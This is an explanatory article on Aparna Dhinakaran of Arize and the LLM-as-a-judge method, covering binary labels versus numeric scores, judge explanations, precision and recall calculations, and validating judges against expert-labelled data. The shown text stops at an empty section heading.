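# Aparna Dhinakaran on LLM-as-a-judge evaluation and its limits

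## Who Aparna Dhinakaran is and how an LLM judge works

Aparna Dhinakaran is a co-founder and the chief product officer of Arize, a San Francisco company that sells software for testing and monitoring AI applications. Since 2024 she has written and lectured on how developers can tell whether a large language model (LLM), an AI system that writes text in reply to a prompt, works as intended in a product. Her usual answer is the LLM judge, a language model that a team prompts to grade the output of another model or application. Engineers also call this method LLM-as-a-judge.

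An LLM judge can read far more output than a team of people could, and it can grade free-form text that simple scoring formulas handle badly. But it also makes mistakes, and much of Dhinakaran's advice is about limiting them. She tells teams to have the judge return a label such as "correct" or "incorrect" instead of relying on a numeric score, to ask it for an explanation, and to test it on examples with trusted answers.

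### From Uber to Arize

Dhinakaran studied computer science and electrical engineering at the University of California, Berkeley. *Aparna Dhinakaran*, a profile by AI Engineer, which organises a conference series where she often speaks, describes her early work at the advertising company TubeMogul. She spent about a month developing an algorithm to detect click-bots and the rest of the summer deploying it. From 2016 to 2019 she worked at Uber, first on product teams and then on Michelangelo, the company's internal platform for storing and running machine-learning models. Engineers there used dashboards, scripts and a lot of manual investigation to work out why a model had failed. In Cerebral Valley's 2024 interview *Arize is expanding the field of AI observability*, she recalled that teams really only found out about a fault when a business figure such as revenue suffered.

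After Uber, she started a PhD in computer vision at Cornell, took leave, and led MonitorML, a startup for monitoring machine-learning models. Arize acquired MonitorML's team in 2020, the year Arize was founded, and according to AI Engineer, she became a co-founder at the time of that deal. The other founder, Jason Lopatecki, is the chief executive. He had run into the same problem with advertising models.

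Arize began with conventional models, such as those that rank products or classify transactions. In April 2023, as customers took up LLMs, it released Phoenix, a free open-source tool that records what an application does and helps developers grade it. The company also sells a managed service, Arize AX. According to *Dynatrace Boosts Its AI Observability Portfolio With Arize Acquisition* (Whiting, 2026), AX's measurements include how often an application hallucinates, meaning it states things with no basis in fact or in its source documents.

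On August 13, 2026, Dynatrace, a larger company that sells monitoring software, announced an agreement to buy Arize for $915 million, with about $815 million in cash and the rest in equity awards for Arize's employees (Dynatrace, 2026). Dynatrace told investors that the market for monitoring AI would exceed $10 billion by 2030. AI Engineer reports that the purchase closed on October 1, and Daws (2026) reported it the next day. Dhinakaran stayed on as Arize's chief product officer, and Phoenix remains open source.

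Arize earns money from evaluation software, so it stands to gain when people follow Dhinakaran's advice to do more evaluation. AI Engineer's *From Signal to PR* gives the company's own count of 1 billion evaluations a year as of August 2026. When it announced the sale, Arize (2026) described its store of recorded agent behaviour as one of the largest in the industry. This commercial interest doesn't make the advice wrong, and Dhinakaran told Cerebral Valley that her team always publishes its code and results, which lets outsiders rerun the experiments. But Arize's figures for its own tools need to be compared with independent ones, because the company sells those tools.

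### Model evals and task evals

Engineers use the word "eval" for two different exercises. Dhinakaran shared a thread explaining the difference on January 31, 2024, in her Arize user forum post *Understanding LLM Model vs Task Evaluations* (Aparna D., 2024).

A model eval ranks models by their answers to a standard set of questions. One set, HellaSwag, gives the start of a short description and several ways to continue it, only one of which makes sense. Another, MMLU, has exam-style questions in subjects from history to medicine. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, publishes a leaderboard of scores on such tests.

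A task eval tests one application, for example by checking whether the search step fetched the right document or whether the reply contains an invented claim. According to an Arize article co-written by Ilya Reznick, the questions vary in a model eval, while in a task eval the question stays the same and the data vary. A team with a chatbot might ask "Is there a hallucination here?" of hundreds of conversations. From here on, an Eval means a task eval, one repeatable test of one aspect of an application's behaviour. A post in the Arize forum, *Understanding Model Evals vs. Task-Based LLM Evaluations*, compares the model eval to the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and the task eval to an assessment of someone's work in a job.

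Application builders have reason to care more about the second question, partly because it comes up more often. A team picks a model once, or at most very infrequently, as Reznick observes, but it needs to know whether the product works for as long as the product runs. A model that does well on a general test may also do less well in a particular application. When Arize asked models to find a fact hidden in a long document, GPT-4 did better than Claude 2.1. When the models also had to use what they found, the order could reverse. Claude 2.1 succeeded nearly four times as often at converting dates, though GPT-4's results improved sharply once the researchers told it to explain itself before answering. Both models are now long out of date, and two models on a handful of tasks don't establish a general rule, but the reversal shows how much a ranking can depend on the task and even on the wording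 of the prompt.

People with no stake in Arize say similar things. Yan, in *Task-Specific LLM Evals that Do & Don't Work*, warns that most off-the-shelf evals "barely correlate with application-specific performance". That criticism also applies to vendors' ready-made checks, and Reznick accepts that teams may have to adapt Arize's prompts to their own case. Open Evals' *What is model evaluation about?*, a guide on Hugging Face's site, says the choice depends on the reader's work, and that general benchmarks are the right tool for someone training a new base model, who wants to measure a wide range of abilities.

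### Why use a judge at all

Once a team has settled on a question, somebody or something has to answer it for every output. People are the obvious choice, but there are often too many outputs for them to review. If a reviewer needed one minute per case, the billion evaluations a year that Arize reports would occupy more than 8,000 people full time. Most teams have far fewer cases, but also far fewer reviewers. User feedback costs little to collect, though it comes only from those who choose to give it.

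Ordinary code is even faster and cheaper, and it is enough for some checks, but it handles meaning poorly. Older automatic scores for generated text, such as BLEU for translations and ROUGE for summaries, count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference text. If the reference is "The phone is on promotion this week," the answer "The phone is not on promotion this week" contains all seven of its words but means the opposite, while "Yes, you can get a discount until Sunday" contains none of them and may be correct.

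Standard machine learning metrics are also poorly suited to evaluating LLM output. Dhinakaran told Cerebral Valley that the builder of a ranking or classification model could use the five standard metrics for that kind of model, whereas an LLM's output raises questions about hallucination, repetition or the clarity of a summary. IEEE Computer Society's *How to Evaluate LLMs and GenAI Workflows Holistically* says that a conventional score works well for spam filtering but gives little indication of whether a piece of writing is clear or well reasoned. In *LLM benchmarks, evals and tests*, the software consultancy Thoughtworks attributes the difficulty to the output, which can be any text.

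A judge avoids this problem because it can assess whether two differently worded sentences agree. Some people find it odd to let one language model mark another. Reznick replies that humans evaluate other humans all the time. That is true, but it isn't evidence that a particular judge is accurate, so a team has to measure the judge's accuracy.

### A judge at work in a shopping assistant

Dhinakaran (2024) demonstrated the method on a shopping assistant in *LLM Evals That Work IRL*, a talk at that year's AI Engineer World's Fair. When a customer types a request, a component called a router, usually an LLM itself, works out what the customer wants and calls one of several functions, such as product search, product details or promotions. That function starts its own chain of steps, which may include more LLM calls, a search engine and an older ranking model. If the router picks the wrong function,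 everything after it goes wrong too, even if the final reply is well written.

In the demonstration a customer had asked whether there were any current promotions for a Samsung phone. The judge's part went roughly as follows.

1. **Collect the material.** Phoenix had recorded a trace, the list of steps the application took to handle the request. For a check on routing, the judge needs the customer's message and the function call. For a check on hallucination it would need the final reply and the documents behind it.
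2. **Fill in the Eval template.** This is the judge's prompt, with slots for the material, a question and a list of allowed answers. A bare version for routing might look like this:

```
Customer's request: {request}
Functions available: {functions}
Function the assistant called: {call}
Did the assistant call the function that fits the request?
Answer "correct" or "incorrect" and explain why.
```

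3. **Receive the verdict.** The judge marked the function call as wrong. Its explanation was that the customer wanted promotions, while the assistant had called product search, which "may not specifically address promotions". It suggested a function that looks up promotions or discounts directly, and the application did have one.
4. **Act on it.** The team adds the failed request to a dataset, changes the router's prompt or the description of the function, and runs the saved cases again to see whether the change helped.

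The second slot in the template, the list of functions, is easy to leave out, but without it a judge can only guess whether the assistant had a better option. The template allows only two answers, which makes the result a binary label. A multi-class label has several possible values, such as "correct", "wrong function" and "no function needed", and a numeric score falls in a range, such as 0 to 10.

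The router must call the right function and pass it the right details, such as which phone the customer means, so Dhinakaran gives each task its own Eval. AI Engineer reports that Arize's own assistant once chose the correct search tool but gave it the wrong parameters. An Eval of the tool choice alone would have missed the error. For the same reason, she grades single operations, the whole trace of one request, and sessions of many exchanges. For long and unpredictable traces, she now also proposes agent judges, which investigate in several steps instead of applying one fixed prompt.

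A developer who has already written down the expected call for a saved request doesn't need a judge. A few lines of code can compare the expected call with the actual one, at no cost and with the same result every time. The judge is useful for live traffic, where nobody has written down the right answer in advance.

### Measuring the judge

The Samsung request is one trace that Dhinakaran chose for a demonstration, and the judge was right about it. To find out how often the judge is right in general, a team runs it on a golden dataset, a set of examples with trusted labels, usually from human experts, and compares the judge's labels with the trusted ones. The text's open-endedness, which conventional measures can't handle, doesn't prevent this comparison because the judge has turned each piece of text into a label, and labels are easy to count.

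The ten cases below are invented. An expert has decided whether the assistant called the right function, and the judge has graded every case twice.

| Case | Request | Function called | Expert | Judge, first run | Judge, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any promotions on this phone? | Product search | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| 2 | Recommend me an e-reader | Customer support | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
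| 3 | Is the blue one cheaper this week? | Product details | Incorrect | Correct | Correct |
| 4 | Show me phones under $300 | Product search | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| 5 | Does this laptop include a charger? | Product details | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |
| 6 | Show me waterproof cameras | Product search | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 7 | My parcel arrived broken | Customer support | Correct | Correct | Correct |
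| 8 | Are headphones discounted today? | Promotions | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 9 | How big is this screen? | Product details | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | I want to return a cable | Customer support | Correct | Correct | Correct |

Precision is the share of the cases flagged by the judge that are actually faulty. In the first run the judge flagged cases 1, 2, 4 and 5, but only cases 1 and 2 were faulty, so precision is 2 out of 4, or 50%. Recall is the share of the faulty cases that the judge flagged. There were three faulty cases and the judge missed case 3, so recall is 2 out of 3, or 67%. When precision is low, engineers spend time repairing things that work, and when recall is low, customers are left with faults that nobody knows about.

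F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 here is 0.57. As a harmonic mean, it stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so it is hard to get a high F1 by doing well on only one of them. A judge that flagged all ten cases would have perfect recall and a precision of 30%. The ordinary average of those is 0.65, but the F1 is 0.46.

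Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can be misleading. The judge's first run agrees with the expert on seven cases out of ten. A judge that answered "correct" every time would also agree on seven, but it would never find a fault. The problem gets worse as faults get rarer, and most outputs in a working product are fine. Reznick therefore tells teams to expect this imbalance and to track precision and recall instead of accuracy.

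Two more terms describe the judge itself. The first, consistency, is whether it gives the same verdict when it grades the same case again. *Current LLM evaluations do not sufficiently measure all we need*, from the National University of Singapore, contrasts ordinary software, whose tests should give reproducible results, with LLMs, whose probabilistic output means the same prompt can produce different answers. A judge is also an LLM, so its verdicts can vary too. In the table, the judge gave a different verdict on case 5 the second time and the same verdict on the other nine cases, so its consistency was 90%.

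Validity is whether the verdict is right, which researchers usually measure by agreement with human experts. A judge can be consistent without being valid. The judge passed the bad call in case 3 twice and flagged the good one in case 4 twice. If it kept giving the same answers, more runs would not reveal either mistake, so someone has to compare its verdicts with the expert's.

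## Choosing what the judge returns: labels, scores and explanations

The judge in the shopping assistant returned one of two labels. Dhinakaran advises against relying on numeric scores, such as marks out of ten. Many teams ask for scores because they seem to carry more information and should show, for example, that a new prompt has slightly improved bad answers. Arize lets Phoenix users choose between binary labels, multi-class labels and scores, but recommends labels in production, on the grounds that scores fluctuate between runs, prompts and models. The research behind that recommendation began with an experiment in March 2024.

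### The 2024 experiment

Dhinakaran and Jolley (2024), in *Why You Should Not Use Numeric Evals for LLM As a Judge*, introduced misspellings into a correctly spelled passage at different rates. They asked GPT-4, Claude and Mixtral-8x7b, the smallest of the three, to score each version from 0 to 10 according to the share of misspelled words. A text with 30% misspelled should get a 3, and one with 80% should get an 8. They repeated the test several times at each level and plotted the median score, so a perfect judge would have produced a straight line.

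GPT-4's median score was 10 for every text with at least 10% of its words misspelled. Claude did slightly better, and Mixtral came closest to the straight line.

In their second test, Dhinakaran and Jolley moved from words to sentences, inserting phrases that expressed sadness into a text and asking the models to score how prevalent the emotion was. A third test did the same with frustration. (The article gives the bottom of this scale as 0 in one place and 1 in another.) GPT-4 gave a 10 to every text in which more than 30% of the sentences were sad, and to every text in which about 70% or more expressed frustration. Across all three tests, GPT-4's median score was right only when the text contained no misspellings or emotional phrases. Mixtral again did best, but not well enough for Dhinakaran and Jolley to recommend numeric scores in production code.

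Claude's scores varied widely across the repeated trials, and it sometimes gave between 1 and 4 to texts with 80% of the words misspelled. GPT-4's scores were tightly grouped, but mostly around the wrong number.

| Words misspelled | Correct score | GPT-4's median score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 1 | 10 |
| 30% | 3 | 10 |
| 80% | 8 | 10 |

Suppose a team's product misspells 80% of its words, and a month of work reduces that to 10%. This judge's average score would be about 10 both before and after, so the team would conclude that the work had achieved nothing. An alarm set at a score of 5 would go off for both versions.

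### Whether labels do better

The experiment is good evidence against using those models' scores for that task. It is much weaker evidence for labels, because Dhinakaran and Jolley never asked a model to return one. They wrote only that categorical evaluation "likely has a lot of promise". A label wouldn't have shown the team in the example the improvement either, although it has the advantage that nobody would expect it to. If asked whether a text contained misspellings, GPT-4 would presumably have answered "yes" at both 10% and 80%, and been right both times.

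The task was also unusual. To estimate the share of misspelled words, a model has to find and count them, count all the words and divide, which a short program with a dictionary does better. A judge that decides whether a reply answers a customer's question doesn't need to calculate a proportion, so it might give useful scores even if it can't count.

Dhinakaran and Jolley acknowledged contrary results. GEMBA, a Microsoft method that asks language models to assess translations, had reported state-of-the-art results with GPT-3.5 and larger models, and several other papers had reported success with numeric scores. They replied that Arize's customers use scores differently from researchers, and that they had designed their tests around practical applications. But judging the quality of a translation seems closer to what most product teams need than estimating the share of misspelled words. Dhinakaran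 and Jolley also concluded that small changes to a prompt can cause huge differences in scores. However, the tests in their article changed the instruction only when the task changed, so they can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the task.

All three models are now old. On September 24, 2025, Dhinakaran and Sri Chavali, an AI engineer at Arize, published a retest, *Testing Binary vs Score Evals on the Latest Models*. Arize says two outside practitioners, Hamel Husain and Eugene Yan, reviewed it. In *Virtual Workshop on Binary vs Score Evaluations Tomorrow!*, David B. (2025) announced a session on the research for October 15. In its invitation, *How To Navigate Binary vs Score Evals*, Arize asked whether the earlier research still held now that models had improved, and described the earlier result as very clear: "binary evals were the way to go". If that refers to the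 March 2024 article, it overstates what the article tested.

Arize's current advice is less absolute. In its guide *LLM-as-a-Judge*, last updated in September 2026, Arize still prefers binary outputs, which it has found more stable "in our experience", but it now considers numeric scores reasonable for comparing versions of a prompt or configurations of a model. This exception is awkward because GPT-4's flat scores would have misled a team making such comparisons. Before relying on scores to compare versions, a team could borrow the method of the 2024 experiment, damaging good outputs by known amounts and checking whether the scores fall accordingly.

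Evidence from outside Arize is mixed. Instacart, the grocery delivery company, compared the two formats while building LACE, its system for grading a customer-support chatbot. sysdesign-wiki's *Binary vs. graded LLM scoring* quotes Instacart's engineers, who found binary scoring "more effective than granular scales" such as 1 to 10, with greater consistency and better alignment with human judgment. The 2024 experiment lacked this direct comparison, and Instacart was choosing a method for its own use. But the comparison covers one chatbot, and the quoted passage gives no figures.

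*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared scores from people with scores from a panel of LLM judges and found the closest agreement on a scale of 0 to 5. It used a version of the intraclass correlation coefficient that tests for absolute agreement, so a judge that always gave one point more than the human raters would lower the coefficient, even if it put every answer in the same order. In *Evaluator Best Practices*, Arize ranks 1 to 3 above 1 to 5, and 1 to 5 above 1 to 10. The study's result fits Arize's warnings about long scales, but it doesn't support a simple rule that fewer options are always better. The study compared grading scales with each other, so it doesn't settle whether a short scale beats a pass/fail label.

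Arize attributes the trouble with scores to the judge grading each answer in a fresh call, so it can't raise a score because an answer is better than the last one. That is true, but it also applies to a judge that returns labels. Both kinds of judge need a description of what each option means. Arize contrasts a vague request for a score from 1 to 5 with an instruction to give 1 if the response cites the retrieved context and 0 if it doesn't. The second prompt is clearly better, but it changes both the scale and the criteria, and the criteria may account for most of the improvement. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) found that the evaluation criteria were critical to a judge's reliability.

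Some of the weakness of scores may also come from the way teams read them. Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, including each number on the scale. Software often keeps only the most probable number. Suppose a judge assigns these probabilities to two answers:

| | Score of 3 | Score of 4 | Score of 5 | Most probable score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
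| Answer A | 5% | 55% | 40% | 4 | 4.35 |
| Answer B | 40% | 55% | 5% | 4 | 3.65 |

When a judge's most probable score is the same for answers A and B, the mean of its possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, can still show that it favours A. In March 2025, Wang, Zhang and Choi reported in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that the mean gave better results than the most probable score. A team can also use the probabilities of labels, since a judge that puts 51% on "incorrect" is much less certain than one that puts 99% on it. Both uses require access to the probabilities, which some model providers don't offer.

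### What a pass/fail label loses

Husain, who teaches courses on evals with Shreya Shankar, makes a more practical case for binary labels. In hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, he objects to Likert scales, ratings that typically run from 1 to 5. He says people disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, and often pick a middle value to avoid a hard decision. Choosing between pass and fail takes less time and forces them to define failure. He warns that these are strong opinions about what usually works, not universal truths.

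Most of this argument concerns human reviewers. GPT-4 had the opposite problem in 2024, since it tended to give scores at the top of the scale rather than in the middle. The argument still matters for an LLM judge because teams test the judge against human labels. If the reviewers can't agree on what a 3 means, their labels don't provide a consistent standard for that test.

Husain also argues that Likert ratings need larger samples to detect a difference, but that depends on how noisy the ratings are. If a rating tracked quality faithfully, reducing it to pass or fail would lose information. For example, if quality followed a bell curve and the cutoff were in the middle, a team using pass/fail labels would need about 1.57 times as many cases to detect a small improvement. Pass/fail labels need fewer cases only when the finer ratings are noisy enough to outweigh this loss.

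The lost information matters most when a team has to choose between two acceptable outputs. Chrome for Developers' *Your mental model for AI testing* gives the example of a motto for a friendly café. "Come get coffee." and "Your morning smile in a cup." both pass, although the second is friendlier. Chrome for Developers suggests a pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees both outputs and picks the better one. This works well for choosing between two prompts, but the winner may still not be good enough to release.

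Langfuse (2026), another vendor of evaluation tools, accepts scores more readily than Arize does. It recommends true/false outputs for questions such as whether a request is out of scope, and numeric scores for "continuous dimensions like helpfulness or faithfulness". Faithfulness, or whether an answer sticks to its sources, can be framed as a yes/no question ("Does this answer contain an unsupported claim?") or as a question of degree ("How much of this answer do the sources support?").

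A team can recover some of the detail by asking several yes/no questions. Husain suggests listing the facts that an answer should include and checking for each one, instead of rating factual accuracy from 1 to 5. A result might then be four out of five. Arize proposes something similar and notes that five binary checks have 32 possible combinations of results. If the team adds up the passes, only six totals are possible, from 0 to 5. People and models agreed most closely on that same range in the grading-scale study, but with separate checks each point has a definite meaning, and an engineer can see which check failed.

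Arize cites *LLM-Rubric*, a 2024 paper by Hashemi and colleagues, to support splitting a judgment into separate criteria. In the paper, a judge with separate criteria had about half the error of a judge that gave one overall score. But the method also calibrated the results, so the improvement may not all come from the separate criteria.

For teams that want one number, Husain recommends on hamel.dev a "pass all" rate, the share of examples that pass every check. This rate is easy to explain, but the judge's mistakes accumulate across checks. Suppose each of five checks wrongly fails a good answer 5% of the time, independently of the others. A flawless answer would then pass all five only 77% of the time (0.95⁵), so a perfect product would appear to fail on almost a quarter of its cases. Husain therefore advises teams to keep each check's results visible. He is more sceptical of complicated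 weighted scores, because a team may be pleased with a rise from 3.2 to 3.7 without knowing what got better for users.

Arize's software also converts labels into numbers, such as 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect". The average is then the share of correct answers, which avoids the problem in the 2024 experiment, where the model had to choose the number itself. Converting three labels needs more care. If "partially relevant" counts as 0.5, a hundred partially relevant documents have the same average as fifty relevant and fifty irrelevant ones, though a user would notice the difference.

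### Explanations and chain-of-thought

Willison (2024), in *Creating a LLM-as-a-Judge that drives business results*, describes Husain's method, in which an expert gives a yes/no verdict and writes a critique to capture nuance that the verdict leaves out. Dhinakaran wants the LLM judge to explain its verdicts too. In the shopping demonstration, the judge's explanation showed why the function call was wrong.

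In an August 2025 Arize article, Chavali, Hutton and Dhinakaran argued for having the judge explain its verdicts. They cited research in which asking for an explanation made repeated verdicts more stable and brought them closer to human ones. Explanations can also reveal a bias, such as marking down long answers, and a team can use them to improve the judge's prompt or train a specialised judge. But the same model writes the explanations, and they may not give the real reason for a verdict. If they keep mentioning length, the team should check whether it affects the verdicts by comparing the labels on long and short answers of similar quality.

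A model writes its output in order, so an explanation that comes after the label can't influence it. Chavali and colleagues therefore recommend putting the explanation first, though they acknowledge that accuracy differed little in one controlled comparison. In their sample prompt, they ask for two to four sentences of reasoning, followed by results for a summary's consistency, relevance, fluency and conciseness, and an overall result. The heading indicates that the judge will return a label, but they ask for "scores" without giving a range or a list of allowed answers, which is the kind of vague request that Arize warns against elsewhere.

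Chain-of-thought prompting has the model work through the problem step by step before it answers. Chavali and colleagues found the evidence for it mixed. It may help when a judgment has several connected parts, such as checking a tool call against the conversation, the available tools and the parameters. On simpler tasks, it has had no effect or has reduced agreement with people. The researchers suspect that some of the reported gains came from better-written prompts, and advise against stock phrases such as "think step by step".

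Wang, Zhang and Choi found that chain-of-thought often made a judge less accurate by narrowing the spread of probability across its possible scores. Once the judge's reasoning has led to a 4, it may put nearly all the probability on 4, and the small preferences that separated answers A and B disappear. The stability that Chavali and colleagues value can therefore come with a loss of information about how close the decision was. Their finding concerns repeated runs, while Wang, Zhang and Choi's concerns the probabilities within a run. Even so, a team that uses mean scores should test its judge with and without the reasoning.

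*Rethinking LLM Judges* tested judges on two sets of competition mathematics solutions that humans had graded. Free-form chain-of-thought often made the grading less consistent and had no significant effect on performance, but carefully structured reasoning often improved agreement with the human grades, compared with asking for a score directly. More elaborate procedures, including debates between models, did worse than simpler ones.

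The pattern was strongest in models trained to reason before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1. This is hard to reconcile with the advice of Chavali and colleagues, who consider explicit chain-of-thought unnecessary for such models because they already reason internally. They allow exceptions for complex tasks, which may include grading a long proof. They also estimate that reasoning models use roughly three to twenty times as many tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, and reserve these models for difficult judgments. Arize now tells teams to start with a cheap, fast judge and compare it with a reasoning model on their golden dataset.

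Arize has also softened its advice on explanations. In August 2025, Chavali and colleagues recommended them for every type of model. By September 2026, Arize was saying that explanations don't always improve a judge and that teams should weigh the benefit against the added cost and delay. In its December 2026 documentation, Arize also offers a "Decision Judge", which answers true/false, multiple-choice and score questions without a written explanation. A team could run this kind of judge on all its traffic and use a second to explain only the cases the first flags. That would keep costs down, but it would produce no explanations for faults the first judge missed.

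## Checking a judge against human labels

A cheap judge can screen all of a team's traffic, but the team also needs to know how many faults the judge misses. A golden dataset gives an estimate. Arize uses such datasets to test the ready-made Eval templates in Phoenix, and it calls these templates "pre-tested".

### What "pre-tested" means in Phoenix

Arize runs a template and a judge model together on a golden dataset, so the precision, recall and F1 it calculates apply to that combination. In the *Overview* of its evaluation library, the company criticises tools that test only the model, because a judge in production is always a model plus a prompt.

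The golden datasets come from public research. Arize's *Use Phoenix Evaluators* lists MS Marco and WikiQA, which pair search questions with text passages, for judging whether a search step retrieved relevant material. WikiToxic supplies comments for the toxicity template, and WikiSQL supplies database queries for the code template. At that stage, Arize aimed for a precision of 70–90% and an F1 of 70–85%.

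Arize's early results for its hallucination template, in *When To Use Hallucination Eval Template*, date from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2 and are now mainly of historical interest.

| Judge model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
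| Gemini Pro | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| PaLM 2 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

With the same template, PaLM 2 raised no false alarms but missed more than half of the hallucinations. Claude 2 caught nearly all of them, but a fifth of the answers it flagged were not hallucinations. An F1 of 0.7 is also easier to reach than it may seem. If half of the test cases were hallucinations, a judge that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.67, as good as Gemini Pro's.

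Arize has since raised its standard. It states in its 2026 documentation that all of Phoenix's LLM templates reach an F1 of 85% or higher on benchmarks, a score only Claude 2 reached in the early table. But it doesn't name the judge models there or give separate figures for precision and recall, so a reader can't tell whether a template tends to miss faults or raise false alarms. Developers can run the test themselves with Arize's *Benchmarking Hallucination Evals*, a code notebook that lists newer judges such as o3 and Claude Opus 4. The notebook comes without results, and its default sample is ten examples, far too few for a reliable figure.

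The templates have also changed. According to Arize's *Changelog*, on February 2, 2026 Phoenix gained a faithfulness evaluator, which checks an answer against the text supplied with it, and Arize deprecated the old hallucination evaluator. Phoenix now has a new hallucination evaluator, which Arize's *Hallucination* describes as comparing the answer with the whole conversation, including the results of tool calls. If a lookup tool returned a refund window of 30 days and the assistant then promised 90 days for electronics, the judge should return "hallucinated". The early figures are weak evidence of how well either replacement works. A score of 1 is also good on the faithfulness evaluator but bad on the new hallucination evaluator.

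### From a benchmark to live traffic

A judge's precision depends partly on how common faults are in the test set. Arize doesn't state the share of hallucinations behind its early table, but half is a reasonable assumption. Its notebook uses HaluEval, a public collection of correct and hallucinated answers, and *LibreEval*, Arize's later study of hallucination judges, drew the two kinds from HaluEval at equal rates.

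If 500 of 1,000 benchmark answers are hallucinated, GPT-4, with a recall of 0.72, catches 360 of them. Those 360 make up 93% of everything it flags, so it flags about 387 answers in all, and 27 of them are good. Its false-alarm rate, the share of good answers it wrongly flags, is 27 out of 500, or about 5.4%.

Suppose that GPT-4 judges 1,000 live answers, of which 100 are hallucinations. It catches 72 of them, but it also flags 5.4% of the 900 good answers, which is about 49. Only 72 of the 121 flagged answers are hallucinations, so GPT-4's precision has dropped from 93% to about 60%, even though the judge hasn't changed.

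The same calculation works for any judge. If *p* is the share of answers that are faulty, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

precision = *pr* ÷ (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

For Claude 2, which had the best F1 in the table, the result is much worse.

| | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on the benchmark | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Implied false-alarm rate | 5.4% | 24% |
| Live hallucinations caught, out of 100 | 72 | 95 |
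| False alarms, out of 900 good answers | 49 | 214 |
| Live precision | 60% | 31% |
| Live F1 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

A team that chose its judge by benchmark F1 would have picked Claude 2, and more than two-thirds of Claude 2's alarms would have been false. A template that meets the 2026 standard could have a similar problem. If its precision and recall are both 85% on a benchmark where half the answers are hallucinated, it wrongly flags 15% of the answers that aren't hallucinated, and its precision on this traffic would be about 39%.

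The assumed 10% is close to the rate Arize found when it asked models to answer questions sincerely from supplied documents. In English, 1,984 of 22,165 answers were hallucinated, or about 9%, though this share is approximate because a panel of LLM judges supplied the labels. For the rest of the dataset, Arize had told the models to hallucinate. Existing judges' recall averaged 22% lower on the natural hallucinations than on the requested ones. If GPT-4's recall fell by the same proportion, it would catch 56 of the 100 live hallucinations instead of 72.

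A precision of 60% may still be good enough. A person who reads 121 flagged answers to find 72 hallucinations saves a lot of time over reading all 1,000. But software that automatically blocked every flagged answer would withhold 49 good ones.

### Building a judge around an expert's labels

A team can label some of its own traffic instead of guessing how well a benchmark's results apply to it. Husain explains how in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a guide based on work with more than 30 companies. The team first finds the person whose judgment matters most, such as a lawyer if the product is a legal assistant. This expert reads a varied set of traces, starting with about 30, and marks each one pass or fail, with a critique detailed enough for a new employee to understand. The team fixes any obvious faults in the product immediately. Then it writes the judge's prompt, using some of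 the critiques as examples, and revises it wherever the judge and the expert disagree.

Husain used this method at Honeycomb, a software company whose Query Assistant turns plain-English requests into database queries. One user asked for the slowest trace, and the assistant wrote a query that found the longest duration without showing which trace it belonged to. Phillip Carter, the company's expert, marked the query as a failure for that reason, and his critique went into the judge's prompt. Husain sent Carter spreadsheets of the judge's verdicts and critiques, and Carter filled in his own. After three rounds, the judge's verdicts matched Carter's in more than 90% of cases.

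Repeated revision may overfit the prompt to the examples it was tuned on, making the judge do worse on new ones. On hamel.dev, Husain and Shankar now recommend labelling 100 to 200 examples for each type of failure and splitting them three ways. Between 10% and 20% can appear in the judge's prompt, and 40% to 45% are for comparing versions of it. The team holds back the rest until it has finished making changes. If the judge does much worse on this last group, the team may have overfitted the prompt and will need a fresh test set after revising it.

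They suggest including 30 to 50 failures in the final test where possible. That is enough to identify a bad judge, but not to reliably tell two fairly good ones apart. If a judge catches 32 of 40 failures, its measured recall is 80%, but its true recall could plausibly be from about 65% to 90%.

Finding 40 failures may be the hardest part. If 2% of a product's answers are faulty, a random sample of 200 will contain about four. Husain and Shankar suggest searching where failures are likely, such as in unusually long traces or those with many retries. A set collected this way has a far higher share of faults than live traffic, so it will overstate the judge's precision on live traffic. The team can measure recall and the false-alarm rate on this set and put them into the formula above, along with a live fault rate estimated from a random sample. The measured recall may still be too high if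 the search found mostly obvious failures.

Changing the material a judge receives can also improve it. In a 2024 experiment for Arize, Dhinakaran and Jolley used GPT-4 Turbo to judge generated queries in SQL, a language for retrieving data from databases. They checked its verdicts by comparing each generated query's results with those of a trusted query for the same question. When the judge saw only the question and the generated query, its F1 was between 0.70 and 0.76. Many of its mistakes came from wrong guesses about the database. In one case, it confused semesters with days.

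Dhinakaran and Jolley then added the full schema, the description of every table and column in the database. To their surprise, the judge got worse. When they included only the tables that the queries used, both false positives and false negatives fell significantly. They gave no F1 for this version, and they arrived at it by studying errors in their own test, so the improvement might be smaller on new questions. They call the judge a "solid proxy" for the quality of generated SQL, which seems generous for an F1 in the low 0.70s. Still, without known answers they would probably have kept the full schema, since more information seems likely to help.

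Dhinakaran made a broader version of this point in a talk at the 2025 AI Engineer World's Fair. According to AI Engineer's summary, she argued that judge prompts need their own improvement loop because a faulty judge can misclassify successful interactions.

That loop needs human labels, even when the judge can run without them. Phoenix's evaluators for tool calls, for example, require no labelled data, and Arize suggests revising the assistant's prompt or the evaluator's prompt and comparing the results. But if the pass rate rises after a team edits the evaluator, the team can't tell from the pass rate alone whether the judge has become more accurate or merely more lenient.

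### Agreement when faults are rare

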